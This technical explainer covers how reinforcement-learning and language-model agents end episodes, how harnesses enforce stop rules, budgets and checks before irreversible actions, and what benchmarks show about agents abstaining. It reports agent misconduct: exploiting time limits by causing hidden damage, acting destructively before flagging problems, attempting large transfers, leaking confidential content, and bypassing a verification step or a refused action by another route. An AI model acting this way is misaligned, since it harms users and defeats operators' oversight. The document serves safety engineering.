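Discounting by $\gamma$ has the same effect on expected return as moving to a zero-reward absorbing state with probability $1-\gamma$ at every step. The chance that the episode is still running after $k$ steps is then $\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an episode lasts about 100 steps on average. A reward 1,000 steps away keeps only 0.004% of its value, so an agent that needs 1,000 tool calls to finish a task would have almost no incentive to try.

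*Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) calculates the discount factor $\gamma$ from a machine's expected life. If a process takes one step an hour and has a 70% chance of lasting 20 years, $\gamma$ should be about 0.999998.

The interpretation assumes that the chance of ending is the same everywhere. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) warns that this can be inaccurate when the ending depends on the agent's state or actions, as ruin usually does. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore uses a continuation probability $\alpha(s,a)$ that can vary with the state and action. On the full server, $\alpha$ would be near 1 for listing files and lower for deleting an unknown folder.

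The rate of ending may also be constant but unknown. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) shows that one standard form of uncertainty about this rate gives the survival curve $1/(1+t/\beta)^\alpha$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ now describe the uncertainty. The curve flattens with time for the same reason that the hazard seems to fall in a mixture of easy and hard tasks.

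### Why a time limit is different

Many algorithms learn a value $V(s)$, the return they expect from state $s$ onwards. After each step they move the estimate towards a target:

$$\text{target} = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the step reached a true ending} \\ r + \gamma V(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a cut-off} \end{cases}$$

No more reward can come after a true ending, so $r$ is the whole return. If the episode was cut off, the task would have continued, so $V(s')$ is used to estimate the rest of the return. Using one estimate to improve another is called bootstrapping.

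Older versions of the interface returned a single flag, "done", whether an episode had terminated or had been cut off by a time limit, and many programmers left out the future value in both cases. In July 2022 the Farama Foundation checked the top four search results for tutorials on a popular learning algorithm, and only one handled the difference correctly. The foundation's *Handling Time Limits* fixes the error by changing one word of code, so that the future value is multiplied by (1 − terminated) instead of (1 − done).

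Treating a training cut-off as a real ending can make an agent's value estimates much too low. Suppose an agent can stay in one state and earn 0.1 per step forever, which is worth $0.1/0.01 = 10$ at $\gamma = 0.99$. If training cuts off every episode after 20 steps and treats the cut-off as an ending, one visit in 20 has the target 0.1 and the other 19 have $0.1 + 0.99V$. The estimate settles at $V = 0.1/(1 - 0.99 \times 0.95)$, or about 1.7. An agent trained this way would choose an ending worth 5 over staying in the state, even though staying is worth 10.

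Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) demonstrated the effect in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* by training three agents on a small grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite one. Each move gave a reward of −1, and episodes stopped after three steps.

- The standard agent treated the time limit as an ending and could not observe the time left. It always headed for the nearest goal, even when it could not get there in time.
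- A second agent also treated the limit as an ending but could observe the time left. It went to the nearest goal if it had enough steps and otherwise stayed put, which is the best policy for a three-step game.
- A third agent bootstrapped at the limit. It always headed for the goal worth 50, which is the best policy if the game has no limit.

Whether an agent should treat a time limit as the end of the task depends on whether the limit exists outside training. If it doesn't, the agent can bootstrap at the limit, meaning it counts the estimated value of the rewards that would have followed. Bootstrapping let an agent trained on 200-step episodes keep a simulated one-legged robot hopping for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

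If the limit is part of the task, the target at the limit is $r$, and the agent needs to observe how much time remains. But an agent that can observe this may learn to exploit the limit. In another example from the same paper, the agent can wait for a reward of 0, or jump into a trap for a reward of 1 and then receive −1 on every later step. The best policy is to jump at the last moment, so that the episode ends before the penalties arrive. When the paper's robot could observe the clock, it similarly learned to leap forward just before time ran out, although the leap would have ended in a fall. A server agent that knows it has one turn left could likewise learn to delete a doubtful folder, if nobody notices the damage until after scoring. Scoring the condition in which the agent leaves the server, as well as the free disk space, removes that incentive.

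### Rewards that make an ending too bad or too good

A programmer can mark every ending correctly and still assign it the wrong reward. Suppose an agent receives 0.1 for each step on which the website stays up, and 5 for finishing the job. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, never finishing is worth 10, so the agent learns to keep the job open. It finishes promptly only if the final reward exceeds $r/(1-\gamma)$, where $r$ is the reward per step. A final reward above 10 would work, but if a colleague later raised $\gamma$ to 0.999, the threshold would rise to 100 and the problem could return. It is safer to remove the per-step reward and reward each piece of progress once.

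The opposite mistake is to penalize time so heavily that failing early scores better than reaching the goal. Suppose each step has a penalty of 1 and a goal worth 20 is 40 steps away. Without discounting, reaching the goal scores −20, while failing immediately with a penalty of 5 scores −5. The programmer could raise the goal's reward above 35, cut the step penalty below 0.625, or raise the failure penalty above 20. These thresholds all depend on the distance to the goal, so a longer task can make failure the better option again. A more robust fix is to also penalize a failed run for the steps it did not take. With a cap of 100 steps, an immediate failure then scores about −105, so failing early no longer avoids the step penalties.

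Ruin is the most dangerous way for an episode to end, because its reward is zero unless someone assigns another value. If every step has a negative reward, an agent that crashes the server on its first action gets a higher total reward than one that works for an hour.

### Biased endings in imitation learning

In adversarial imitation learning, the rewards come from a classifier rather than a programmer. The classifier, called the discriminator, learns to tell an expert's actions from the agent's, and the agent earns a reward for actions that resemble the expert's. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) found that common versions of this method learn rewards for ordinary steps but leave the absorbing state's reward at zero.

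One common reward formula, $-\log(1 - D)$, where $D$ is the discriminator's estimate that the action came from the expert, is never negative. Longer episodes can therefore accumulate more reward, and the agent learns to avoid ending them. In a three-state example, the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 to the goal, while the agent goes back from 2 to 1 once before finishing. The ideal discriminator gives the step from 1 to 2 a reward of 0.69, the step to the goal 1.10 and the step back zero. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, the expert's route has a total reward of 1.78 and the route with the loop 2.44, so the agent scores higher than the expert by taking longer. The alternative, $\log D$, is never positive, which rewards an agent for ending the episode early.

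An agent can learn much of some tasks from the sign of the reward alone. Kostrikov and colleagues froze an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 for everything, so the reward contained no information about the expert. An agent trained with this reward still reached about a third of the expert's score on the one-legged robot, because staying upright is most of that task. On tasks where a simulated arm had to reach or push a block quickly, the positive reward formula failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

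Their correction adds an input that marks a state as absorbing and lets the discriminator learn a reward $r_a$ for it. The return from the last real step becomes

$$R_T = r(s_T, a_T) + \frac{\gamma\, r_a}{1 - \gamma},$$

so an ending that the expert also reaches can be worth as much as carrying on. In practice, training was much more stable when the algorithm learned this value step by step than when it used the formula directly. With the correction the simulated arm quickly learned both tasks. The experiments are all in simulated robotics, but the bias follows from the sign of the rewards and would arise in any task with a zero-reward ending.

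### Death in the theory of universal agents

The same result appears in the theory of AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that considers every environment a computer program could describe. Some of these programs stop producing output, so AIXI's probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, meaning it stops receiving observations and taking actions. They prove that every policy has the same value as it would if death were an absorbing state with zero reward.

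The range of rewards therefore determines whether the agent avoids death or seeks it. An agent that knows its environment and receives rewards between 0 and 1 avoids any action that is certain to kill it. If all its rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example with two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 1, while the risky one gives a reward of 2 but half the time ends the process instead. A reward at step $t$ is weighted by $2^{-t}$, so always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3. Subtracting 3 from both rewards changes these values to −2 and −1/3, which makes the risky action better. If neither action could end the process, the subtraction would leave their order unchanged.

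Martin and colleagues also show that surviving makes AIXI overconfident that it is safe. Suppose an agent gives even odds to two hypotheses, that its actions are safe and that each carries a 10% chance of death. If it survives 20 steps, its belief in the danger falls to about 11%, whether or not the danger is real. Only its own death would be evidence of the danger, and it cannot learn from that. An agent that never takes a risky action learns nothing about it and can go on believing it is deadly. Operators can also become overconfident if ruin destroys the log of a run, because the surviving logs make the agent look safer than it is.

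Wyeth and Hutter question whether the missing probability should be interpreted as death. A program that stops predicting may only reflect the agent's ignorance of what comes next, and they know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of dying. Their objection concerns the meaning of AIXI's beliefs, so it does not affect the result about reward signs in ordinary training, where the programmer deliberately adds the zero-reward ending.

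### Language-model agents that run out of turns

Agents built on language models typically receive one reward, at the end of the run. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) formalises this by assigning a reward to the last piece of text and zero to everything before it. A run that hits a limit on turns or length therefore stops before receiving any reward, and the trainer has to decide how to score it.

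Bootstrapping needs a learned value $V(s')$, which a popular method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, does without. It samples a group of runs at the same task and gives each an advantage, its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation. Training makes runs with positive advantages more likely and runs with negative ones less likely. Take a group of eight runs with two right answers (reward 1), two wrong answers (reward 0) and four runs that the limit cut off. The trainer's choice gives these advantages:

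| Treatment of cut-off runs | Right answer | Wrong answer | Cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score as wrong (0) | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Score below wrong (−1) | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| Mask (leave out of the update) | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0 |

Scoring a cut-off run as wrong teaches the agent to answer before the limit if it has any chance of being right. Scoring it −1 makes even a wrong answer better than average in this group, so the agent may learn to guess. *Video-o3* (2026) masks runs that exceed its turn or context limit, which has the same effect as giving them the average score. Here the average is 0.25, so an agent with less than a 25% chance of being right does better to continue until it is cut off.

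Evidence on these choices comes mostly from models that write one long answer to a problem. *DAPO* (2025) found that penalising cut-off answers punished sound reasoning for being long, and that masking them made training more stable and successful. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion. With a limit of 8,000 tokens (word fragments), about 40% of answers were cut off at first, yet penalising them produced a model that used fewer tokens and could still improve in later stages.

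*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) suggests that the length of the limit matters. Masking clearly helped at 8,000 tokens, made almost no difference at 24,000 and was worse than penalising at 32,000, where the penalised model also wrote shorter answers. A short limit cuts off many good answers, but the answers that exceed a long limit are more often rambling. This does not explain Skywork's result at 8,000 tokens, so a trainer would have to test both options on the model being trained.

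Several agent projects use masks. *Training Multi-Image Vision Agents via End2End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) masks runs that exceed the limits or give no answer, partly to avoid discouraging long exploration. *DeepSWE Preview*, a coding agent, masks runs that fill the context, take 20 minutes or reach the step limit. NVIDIA's *SWE-RL (Stages 2.1–2.2)* uses the same kind of filter for a coding agent limited to 200 turns and one hour. Tests can be stricter than training, as in Epoch AI's reported results for a coding benchmark also named DeepSWE, where timeouts and context overruns count as failures.

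Another option is to remove or soften the limit. *Beyond Turn Limits* (2025) lets a search agent keep working by sliding a window over its history, so that a full context no longer ends the run. *LexiHorizon* (2026) sends an overlong search back to its starting context, up to a maximum number of resets. Resetting suits an agent that only reads, but an agent that had deleted a folder would restart with no memory of the deletion, while the folder would still be missing from the server.

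Some training methods directly reward the agent for stopping. In *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks* (2025), only runs that submit an answer can earn a positive reward, and a run that exceeds the turn limit scores −1. This is meant to teach the agent to recognize when it has gathered enough information. Based on the arithmetic in the table, this scoring could also encourage the agent to guess when it is near the limit.

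Asking for help needs a separate reward. *Beyond Turn Limits* gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for an incorrect one, so a request for clarification would earn no more than a wrong answer. If handing the task over earned a reward of $h$, the agent would do better to hand it over whenever its chance of answering correctly was below $h$. A high $h$ is risky early in training. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time and earns 0.3 for handing over can learn to hand over every task and so get no practice.

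### A checklist for auditing an environment's endings

1. List every way an episode can end, including crashes and limits in the harness. Mark each as part of the task or as a cut-off.
2. Check that the target is $r$ at true endings and $r + \gamma V(s')$ at cut-offs. A one-state test that pays 0.1 per step, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and a 20-step limit, should give a value near 10 and not 1.7.
3. If the limit will also apply in service, treat it as a true ending and let the agent observe the time left.
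4. Write down the reward for each ending beside the value of carrying on for ever and the value of the longest route to the goal. Look for endings that have a reward of zero only because nobody set one.
5. Add a constant to every reward before the ending and solve or retrain a small version of the task. If the best policy changes, the agent is responding to the length of the episode.
6. Train once on a reward that is the same at every step. Any improvement comes from the sign of the reward and the placing of the endings.
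7. Plant a ruin, such as deleting the only copy of a file, and confirm that the run scores worse than a hand-over, even if the agent goes on to finish the task.
8. Delay the visible damage until after the last turn, and check that the score still includes it.
9. Give handing over its own reward, and watch how often the agent uses it as training proceeds.
10. Count cut-offs and last-turn answers throughout training. A rise in cut-offs suggests that running out the clock has become worthwhile, and a rise in wrong answers on the last turn suggests guessing.

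## Writing stop rules for a working agent

Once an agent is in service, its mistakes affect real files and money, so the operator has to decide in advance what will end a run. For example, an online shop's refund agent might be able to look up orders, read the returns policy, issue refunds through a payment company and email the customer. The designer of its stop rules first defines what counts as done, then how much a run may consume and how to recognise a stuck run. The designer then decides which actions need a check beforehand and how to handle the loss of a tool or a permission.

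### A definition of done that code can check

Agent frameworks are ready-made software for building harnesses. OpenAI's *Running agents* defines a run as done when the model produces text without a tool call, as in the basic agent loop. A reply such as "Your refund is on its way" meets this definition even if no refund has been issued.

A stronger definition lists facts that the harness can look up. The shop's run is done when the payment company's records show the right refund against the order and the mail system shows a message to the customer. A justified refusal must also count as done, with the agent citing a clause of the returns policy in place of the payment record. Otherwise the agent could finish only by paying. When the agent sends its final message, the harness checks these facts. If any are missing, it sends the agent back to work with a list of them. It sends the agent back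 at most twice, because the agent may be unable to supply what is missing.

The check prevents a run from ending too early. If the harness also runs the check after every payment and email, it can end a run when the work is complete but the agent has not noticed. Cemri and Pan (2025) applied a taxonomy of failures to 1,642 logged runs of multi-agent systems, in which several model-driven agents share a task. Agents being unaware of the conditions for ending accounted for 12.4% of the labelled failures, premature endings for 6.2% and repeated steps for 15.7%. These are shares of failures, so they do not show how often runs end badly. The models are now old, and another model did most of the labelling.

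Sometimes an agent correctly decides to stop, but the software around it mishandles the decision. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) classifies 944 problem reports from 21 projects. Its categories include endless loops, runs that continue after a valid signal to stop, and runs that stop too soon. In one report, an agent terminated but the program around it kept going. In another, a chain of agents stopped after the first one. The done check should therefore cover the whole task and sit in the outermost loop, where passing it ends the run.

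A done check can only detect errors in the items on its list. If the shop's list left out the amount, a refund of 6 instead of 60 would pass.

### Limits on turns, time, tokens and money

A run that never passes the done check has to end some other way. A harness can easily count turns, time, tokens and money, and a limit on any of them stops a run that would otherwise continue forever, even if nobody foresaw the cause. These limits are often off by default. Docker's agent framework, as described in *Budget*, doesn't limit money, tokens or working time unless the operator sets a ceiling. The kit described in Anthropic's *agent loop* has no limit on turns or money until a developer adds one, although Anthropic recommends a budget for agents in production.

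Each measure has its own gaps.

- **Turns.** In Anthropic's kit, a turn is one pass through the loop, and the closing message counts as one. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that repairs failing tests in four turns, where a cap of two would end the run before the agent edited anything. One turn can also contain several tool calls, so a cap of ten turns does not limit the agent to ten refunds.
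- **Time.** Docker counts only the time that agents spend working, so that the limit does not expire while a user is reading. By that measure, a refund waiting for a manager's approval would never time out. It needs a separate deadline by the clock.
- **Money.** Docker's money ceiling ignores any model without a listed price, such as one that a company hosts itself, unless the operator enters a price. A token ceiling still works in that case.

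Spending can also exceed the ceiling. Docker checks spending between turns, and Anthropic's kit checks it after each model response, because the response's cost isn't available until then. With a ceiling of 0.50 and responses that cost up to 0.04 each, a single agent could spend almost 0.54.

The designer can use past runs to choose the numbers. If 99% of the shop's successful runs took 18 turns or fewer, a cap of 25 would cause very few false stops.

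These limits belong in the harness because an agent can disobey its prompt or lose part of it. When a conversation grows too long, Anthropic's kit replaces older messages with a summary, which may leave out early instructions. Anthropic suggests putting lasting rules in a file that the kit adds to every request so that they aren't lost, but the agent can still disobey them.

It still helps to tell the agent how much of its allowance remains. LangGraph, a framework from LangChain, raises an error when a run reaches its maximum number of steps. According to LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT*, the cause is often an infinite loop. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, a developer posting as nirgi reported that the caller does not get the partial work back after this error. LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit* solves this with a counter of remaining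 steps, so the run can return what it has before it reaches the limit. A designer can therefore set a soft limit, at which the agent has to wrap up, and a hard limit a few turns later.

A second counter can run outside the harness, in a gateway such as LiteLLM, which relays an agent's calls to model providers. The example in LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets* caps a session at 25 calls and 5 dollars, after which the gateway rejects further calls with error 429. This works even if the harness's own counter is faulty. But the gateway identifies a session by a label that the caller supplies, and its counters expire after an hour by default. A harness that sends a new label with every retry therefore gets a fresh allowance each time, and a long run may get one too. Error 429 also commonly means that a service is temporarily busy, so a harness may keep retrying when it should end the run.

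### Recognising a stuck run

Limits end a stuck run only after it has used up its allowance. A rule against repetition could end it sooner, but many successful runs also repeat steps. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied Cemri and Pan's taxonomy to runs by several models. It found repeated steps in 71% of successful runs by Google's Gemini 3 Flash and 59% of failed ones. If half of all runs succeed, a rule that ended every run with a repeated step would stop 71 runs that were going to succeed for every 59 that were going to fail.

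A better rule counts a call as a repeat only if its tool, arguments and result all match an earlier call's. The harness should look back over several turns, since a stuck agent may alternate between two failing calls. Calls that are supposed to repeat, such as checking whether a payment has cleared, need an exemption with its own time limit. The rule misses an agent that keeps rewording the same search and learns nothing from it.

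A more ambitious approach is to test whether the work is still improving. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, studied a loop in which one agent drafts an answer and another, the critic, comments on it. A program converts each draft into an embedding $e_t$, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The change between consecutive drafts is

$$d_t = 1 - \cos(e_t, e_{t-1}),$$

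which is 0 if the two embeddings point in the same direction. The full rule stops the loop at the first of these conditions to hold:

1. The critic approves the draft.
2. The change has been below 0.06 for two rounds in a row.
3. A quality score from a judge model has not risen since the previous round.
4. The loop has reached its maximum, here six rounds.

Shrivastava generated six rounds of drafts for each of 60 test questions and then applied every rule to the same drafts. The rules' results could therefore differ only because of where each one stopped. Quality after six rounds was 0.670 on a scale from 0 to 1.

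| Rule | Average rounds | Tokens, compared with six rounds | Quality, compared with six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 1 | −86% | +0.030 |
| Three rounds | 3 | −53% | +0.001 |
| Small change, or six rounds | 3.92 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Critic's approval, or six rounds | 6 | 0% | 0 |
| All four conditions | 2.40 | +129% | −0.004 |

Stopping when the meaning settled saved 38% of the tokens with no detectable loss of quality. A fixed cap of three rounds saved more, as it was bound to, because the semantic rule needs two small changes in a row and so can't stop before round three. Stopping when the critic approved saved no tokens. The full rule stopped early but used more than twice as many tokens as running all six rounds, because the judge had to score every draft.

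For each question, the best draft scored on average 0.115 higher than the sixth. Finding the best draft required comparing all the quality scores, and none of the practical rules came close to matching it. The judge's scores were also too noisy to rule out a quality loss of 0.02 for either the semantic rule or the three-round cap.

The questions had short answers that often needed only one draft, and the same small model wrote and judged the drafts. Longer work might benefit more from extra rounds. Even so, anyone proposing a more sophisticated stop rule should compare it with a lower cap as well as the existing one, and include the computation needed to run the rule.

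Text similarity is also a weak measure of progress for an agent that acts. "Refund 1 of 3 paid" and "refund 2 of 3 paid" are almost the same sentence, but the second reports progress. For the refund agent, the harness can instead count new facts in the case record, such as a confirmed delivery date. The agent's own judgement and predictors trained on past runs can supplement these rules.

### A check before any irreversible action

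None of the rules so far can prevent a single bad payment, because they take effect between turns. Docker's time limit, for instance, does not interrupt a tool that has already started. An irreversible action needs a check after the model requests it and before the tool runs. In Anthropic's kit, a developer can add this check as a hook, which is code that can reject the tool call.

The shop's harness looks up what the customer paid and how much the shop has already returned, and it rejects any refund above the difference. A person decides on valid refunds above a set threshold. The threshold has to apply to the total refunded on the order, because otherwise an agent that can refund only 100 without approval could refund 150 in two parts.

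The check covers only the actions the designer listed. An agent with a general tool, such as a command line, might reach the payment company by another route, so it is safer for only the harness to hold the payment password. An approval can also go out of date. If a manager approves a refund at noon and a colleague pays it by hand at one, the agent's payment at two would be a duplicate. The harness should look up the balance again immediately before paying, even when a person has approved the payment.

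### Lost permissions and broken tools

An agent can keep running after a tool call is rejected. In Anthropic's kit, the agent receives the rejection as if it were the tool's result, and it typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. Trying another approach is useful when a search tool is down, but risky when someone has refused to allow the action. For example, an agent that is not allowed to refund a card might issue a gift card for the same amount.

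In an example from OpenAI's documentation, a user asks an agent to delete a production database, and a reviewer rejects the call. The harness then tells the model to ask for confirmation or propose something safer. If the operator wants a refusal to be final, the harness has to end the run or block every tool that could have the same effect as the rejected call.

The harness's response should depend on the kind of failure. It can retry a failed lookup, but it should hand the task over if it loses a permission. A payment request that times out is harder to handle because the money may have moved. Sending the request again could pay the customer twice, so the harness should ask the payment company what happened to the first request. If it can't find out, a person has to investigate. Stopping the agent from outside can also interrupt actions and leave it unclear whether they took effect.

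This rule fails when a tool returns the wrong error message. If an expired permission produces the message "order not found", the agent may refuse a refund to a customer who is entitled to one.

### Precedence, shared limits and overrides

Several rules can apply at once. Suppose the agent completes the task by sending the last email and exceeds its budget on the same turn. If the harness recorded only that the run had hit its budget, staff would have to reopen a completed case and might pay the refund again. A sensible order is to check outside stops and the rules that prevent irreversible loss first, then whether the task is done, and then the limits and whether the agent is stuck.

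The order of the lines in the code matters too. In Shrivastava's simplified listing, the first line always continues after round one, since there is no earlier draft to compare. That line comes before the one that enforces the maximum, so the function would not enforce a maximum of one round. The loop around the function would still stop, because it keeps its own count, which is a good argument for having a second counter. The design's maximum, which no setting can switch off, is worth copying. So is its use of a single function to decide when to stop and supply the recorded reason, which ensures that the record always matches the decision.

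Limits also have to cover everything a run starts. If an agent with a budget of 0.50 could start ten sub-agents with 0.50 each, the run could spend 5.50. In Docker's framework, agents that use the same named budget draw on a single total, and a budget for the whole run covers every sub-agent. Anthropic's kit counts sub-agents' spending towards the cap. Once the total reaches the cap, the kit blocks new sub-agents and stops any still working in the background. One sub-agent can still use up a shared budget before the others begin. Docker lets a designer prevent this by giving a sub-agent a smaller budget in addition to the shared one.

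Some limits on actions also have to apply across runs. A daily limit on the shop's refunds needs one counter shared by all runs, and each run has to reserve its amount before paying. Otherwise, two runs at the same time could each pay out 30 when only 40 is left for the day.

A person should be able to override some stop rules. When a run in Docker's framework reaches its maximum number of iterations, the user can choose to continue. When a run reaches its budget, it ends, and raising the budget requires editing the configuration. This difference makes sense because a person looking at a run with many turns may see that it is progressing well, whereas the budget is the amount the operator has decided to risk.

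The agent should not be able to override any rule. A person's override should apply to one named case, and the record should include who gave it.

### A specification for the refund agent

In the specification below, one run handles one customer's request. The agent may start up to two sub-agents to read photographs and correspondence. The sub-agents cannot make payments, and they share all the run's limits. The harness applies the rules from top to bottom. The numbers are illustrative.

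| | Rule | Ending | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A member of staff orders a stop | Stopped | None |
| 2 | A payment's status is still unknown 5 minutes after a timeout | Handed over, urgent | None |
| 3 | The agent loses permission to pay, or the order system fails three times in a row | Handed over | None |
| 4 | The agent twice requests more than the customer is owed (the harness blocks both requests) | Handed over | None |
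| 5 | A refund would take the order's total above 100 or the day's total above 2,000 | Pause, then handed over if a manager refuses or does not answer within 4 hours | A manager, for that order and amount |
| 6 | The done check passes | Finished | None |
| 7 | The run reaches 0.50 in model costs, 200,000 tokens or 10 minutes of working time | Stopped | None during the run |
| 8 | The run reaches 25 turns, counting all agents | Pause, then stopped if nobody extends it within an hour | Staff, once, for 10 more turns |
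| 9 | The same call gives the same result three times, or eight turns add no fact to the case record | Handed over | None |

When a rule leads to "handed over", the agent gets one last turn, without tools, to write a note for staff. When a rule leads to "stopped", the agent gets no further turn, and the harness compiles the facts instead. Either way, the case goes into the staff queue.

A soft limit also takes effect five turns before the limit in rule 8. From then on, the harness blocks new payments, because the agent needs the remaining turns to confirm a payment and write to the customer.

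Suppose a customer wants 60 back for a broken lamp. The agent reads the order and the policy, and on turn 9 it requests the refund. The harness confirms that the customer paid 60 and has had nothing back, and reserves 60 from the day's total. The payment company does not answer in time. Instead of paying again, the harness asks for the status of the request, and 40 seconds later it learns that the payment went through. The agent then tries to email the customer, but the mail tool returns the same error three times. Rule 9 ends the run and leaves this record:

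```
ending:         handed over
rule:           9, same call and result three times (send email)
refund:         60.00 paid, confirmed by payment company
customer told:  no
turns:          13 of 25
model cost:     0.21 of 0.50
next step:      staff to email the customer
```

The record lists the ending and the refund separately because neither can be inferred from the other. Somebody who saw only the word "failed" might pay the customer a second time, and nobody would send the email if the task were marked "finished".

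Some frameworks make this kind of mistake easy. OpenAI's kit normally raises an error at the turn limit, but a developer can replace the error with a final output, such as an apology. A program that reads only the final output would treat the apology as the agent's answer. Anthropic's kit labels each result as a success or a particular kind of error. It also has a stop reason field, but according to Anthropic's *stop reasons*, when a run hits its turn limit, this field holds the reason from the model's last message before the limit. Docker's test reports record a budget stop but don't change whether the run passed, so a run that hit its budget limit can still count as a pass.

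The shop's harness avoids the problem by writing "unfinished" in the record when a run starts. Only the done check can change that to "finished", so a run that crashes still appears as unfinished and goes to staff.

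## How well agents recognise for themselves that they should stop

A harness can check a balance or count turns, but some reasons to stop appear only in text that the model has to interpret. Suppose a customer who bought two lamps writes "please refund the lamp". None of the refund agent's stop rules takes effect, because either refund is within what the customer paid. The agent has to notice the ambiguity and ask which lamp. In 2026, several research groups measured abstention, which is an agent's own decision to refuse, ask or hand over instead of acting. They found that agents often miss good reasons to stop, and that telling them to be careful can make some of them nearly useless.

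### Testing abstention with pairs of tasks

An agent that declines everything would get full marks on a test made up only of tasks it should decline. To avoid this, *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments with tools for jobs such as sending email and deleting files. In one task of each pair, the agent should act. The other task has one change to the instruction, the data or the tools that makes acting wrong. For the shop, a pair could be the same refund request from a customer with one lamp on the account and from a customer with two.

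An agent passes a pair of tasks only if it acts in the first and abstains in the second, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that ignored the content and acted with probability $p$ would pass a pair with probability $p(1-p)$, which is at most 25%.

There are eight kinds of change. The agent can spot five before using any tool: a missing detail, an ambiguous request, contradictory constraints, unusually high stakes, or the lack of a suitable tool. The other three appear only during the run, when a tool fails, two sources disagree or a new risk emerges.

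Two checks determine the score. A program searches the log for the critical action, such as a payment, and a judge model checks the agent's final message for a refusal or a question. An agent that halts without refusing or asking a question does not pass. About half of the tasks require only a report, so they have no critical action and the score depends only on the judge model.

Liu and colleagues ran 17 models. These are the two best, the most lopsided and the average:

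| Model | Acts when it should | Abstains when it should | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Mean of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

In the three kinds of task where the problem appears during the run, 74% of failures came after a tool had already returned the warning to the agent, so making agents look things up more often would not fix most of them. In one run, GPT-5.4 repeated a label marking a document as confidential and then produced the protected content anyway.

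Agents did best when they lacked a suitable tool, passing 67% of those pairs on average. They did worst when two sources disagreed, passing only 28% of those pairs. For example, a file's own data might give its version as 2024 while a registry gives 2025. A refund agent faces the same difficulty if the courier's record and the customer's email disagree about whether a parcel arrived.

The models were not noticeably more likely to abstain correctly when the stakes were higher. They did so in 58.5% of the tasks that would have changed something in the environment and in 61.8% of those that were only requests for information.

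### Four ways a run can end when the agent should abstain

| Outcome | Did the agent act? | Did it refuse or ask at the end? | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful abstention | No | Yes | 59.9% |
| Implicit abstention | No | No | 17.8% |
| No abstention | Yes | No | 19.7% |
| Post-hoc abstention | Yes | Yes | 2.6% |

(The 59.9% counts all runs equally, while the 59.1% in the earlier table gives equal weight to the eight kinds of task.)

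Implicit abstention does no direct damage, but nobody learns that the task needs attention. A customer could wait for a refund that the agent had silently decided not to pay.

Post-hoc abstention, in which the agent stops only after doing the damage, is the most deceptive outcome because the final message looks like a sensible hand-over. In one task, a user asks the agent to cancel a flight and rebook, but the rebooking instructions contradict each other. A careful agent would make sure that the new booking was possible before cancelling anything. Seven models cancelled first and only then pointed out the contradiction. Their runs had already reached ruin at the cancellation, which would have left a real traveller with no flight.

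The 2.6% understates how common this is where it matters, because half of the tasks involve no critical action. The other half produced 98 of the 115 cases, or about 4% of the runs on those tasks. The rate was 10.1% for GPT-5.1 and 8.6% for GPT-5.2.

Three models tried to transfer 5 million dollars when they should have abstained, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account held too little money.

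### Why skill at tasks does not carry over

In each row of the table of models, the share of pairs passed is close to the product of the other two figures. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 90.5% of 65.4% is 59.2%, and the measured share is 59.5%. We would expect this if an agent's success at a task were unrelated to whether it notices the reason to stop in that task's twin. Liu and colleagues checked this pair by pair and found a slightly negative correlation, averaging −0.10.

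Incentives are one plausible explanation. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues that developers select agents for completing tasks. Tests and training rewards that give no credit for asking encourage guessing, and the paper calls the resulting tendency compliance bias. This explanation fits the finding that 16 of the 17 models scored higher on acting than on abstaining, though neither paper tests it by training the same model under different incentives.

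Persistence may also contribute, since a skilled agent may treat a safeguard as another obstacle to get around. In one of the AgentAbstain runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not use a required verification step and bypassed it with another tool.

Abstention can improve with training, however. In the Claude and Gemini families, newer models scored 13 and 22 percentage points higher on abstaining, respectively, and passed a larger share of pairs. In the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families, newer models got better at acting but worse at abstaining. An operator therefore can't assume that upgrading to a more capable model will make an agent better at stopping.

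These results have several limits. Language models generated the sandboxes and tasks, although three people reviewed a sample of 100 pairs and rated between 94% and 98% of them as well designed. Each model attempted each task once. With 30 to 39 pairs of each kind, a model's score on one kind has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so small differences mean little. The judge, GPT-5.4, was also one of the models tested. Developers have since released successors to many of the 17 models, and the scores may not apply to these newer models.

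### Recognising a task that will not fit the budget

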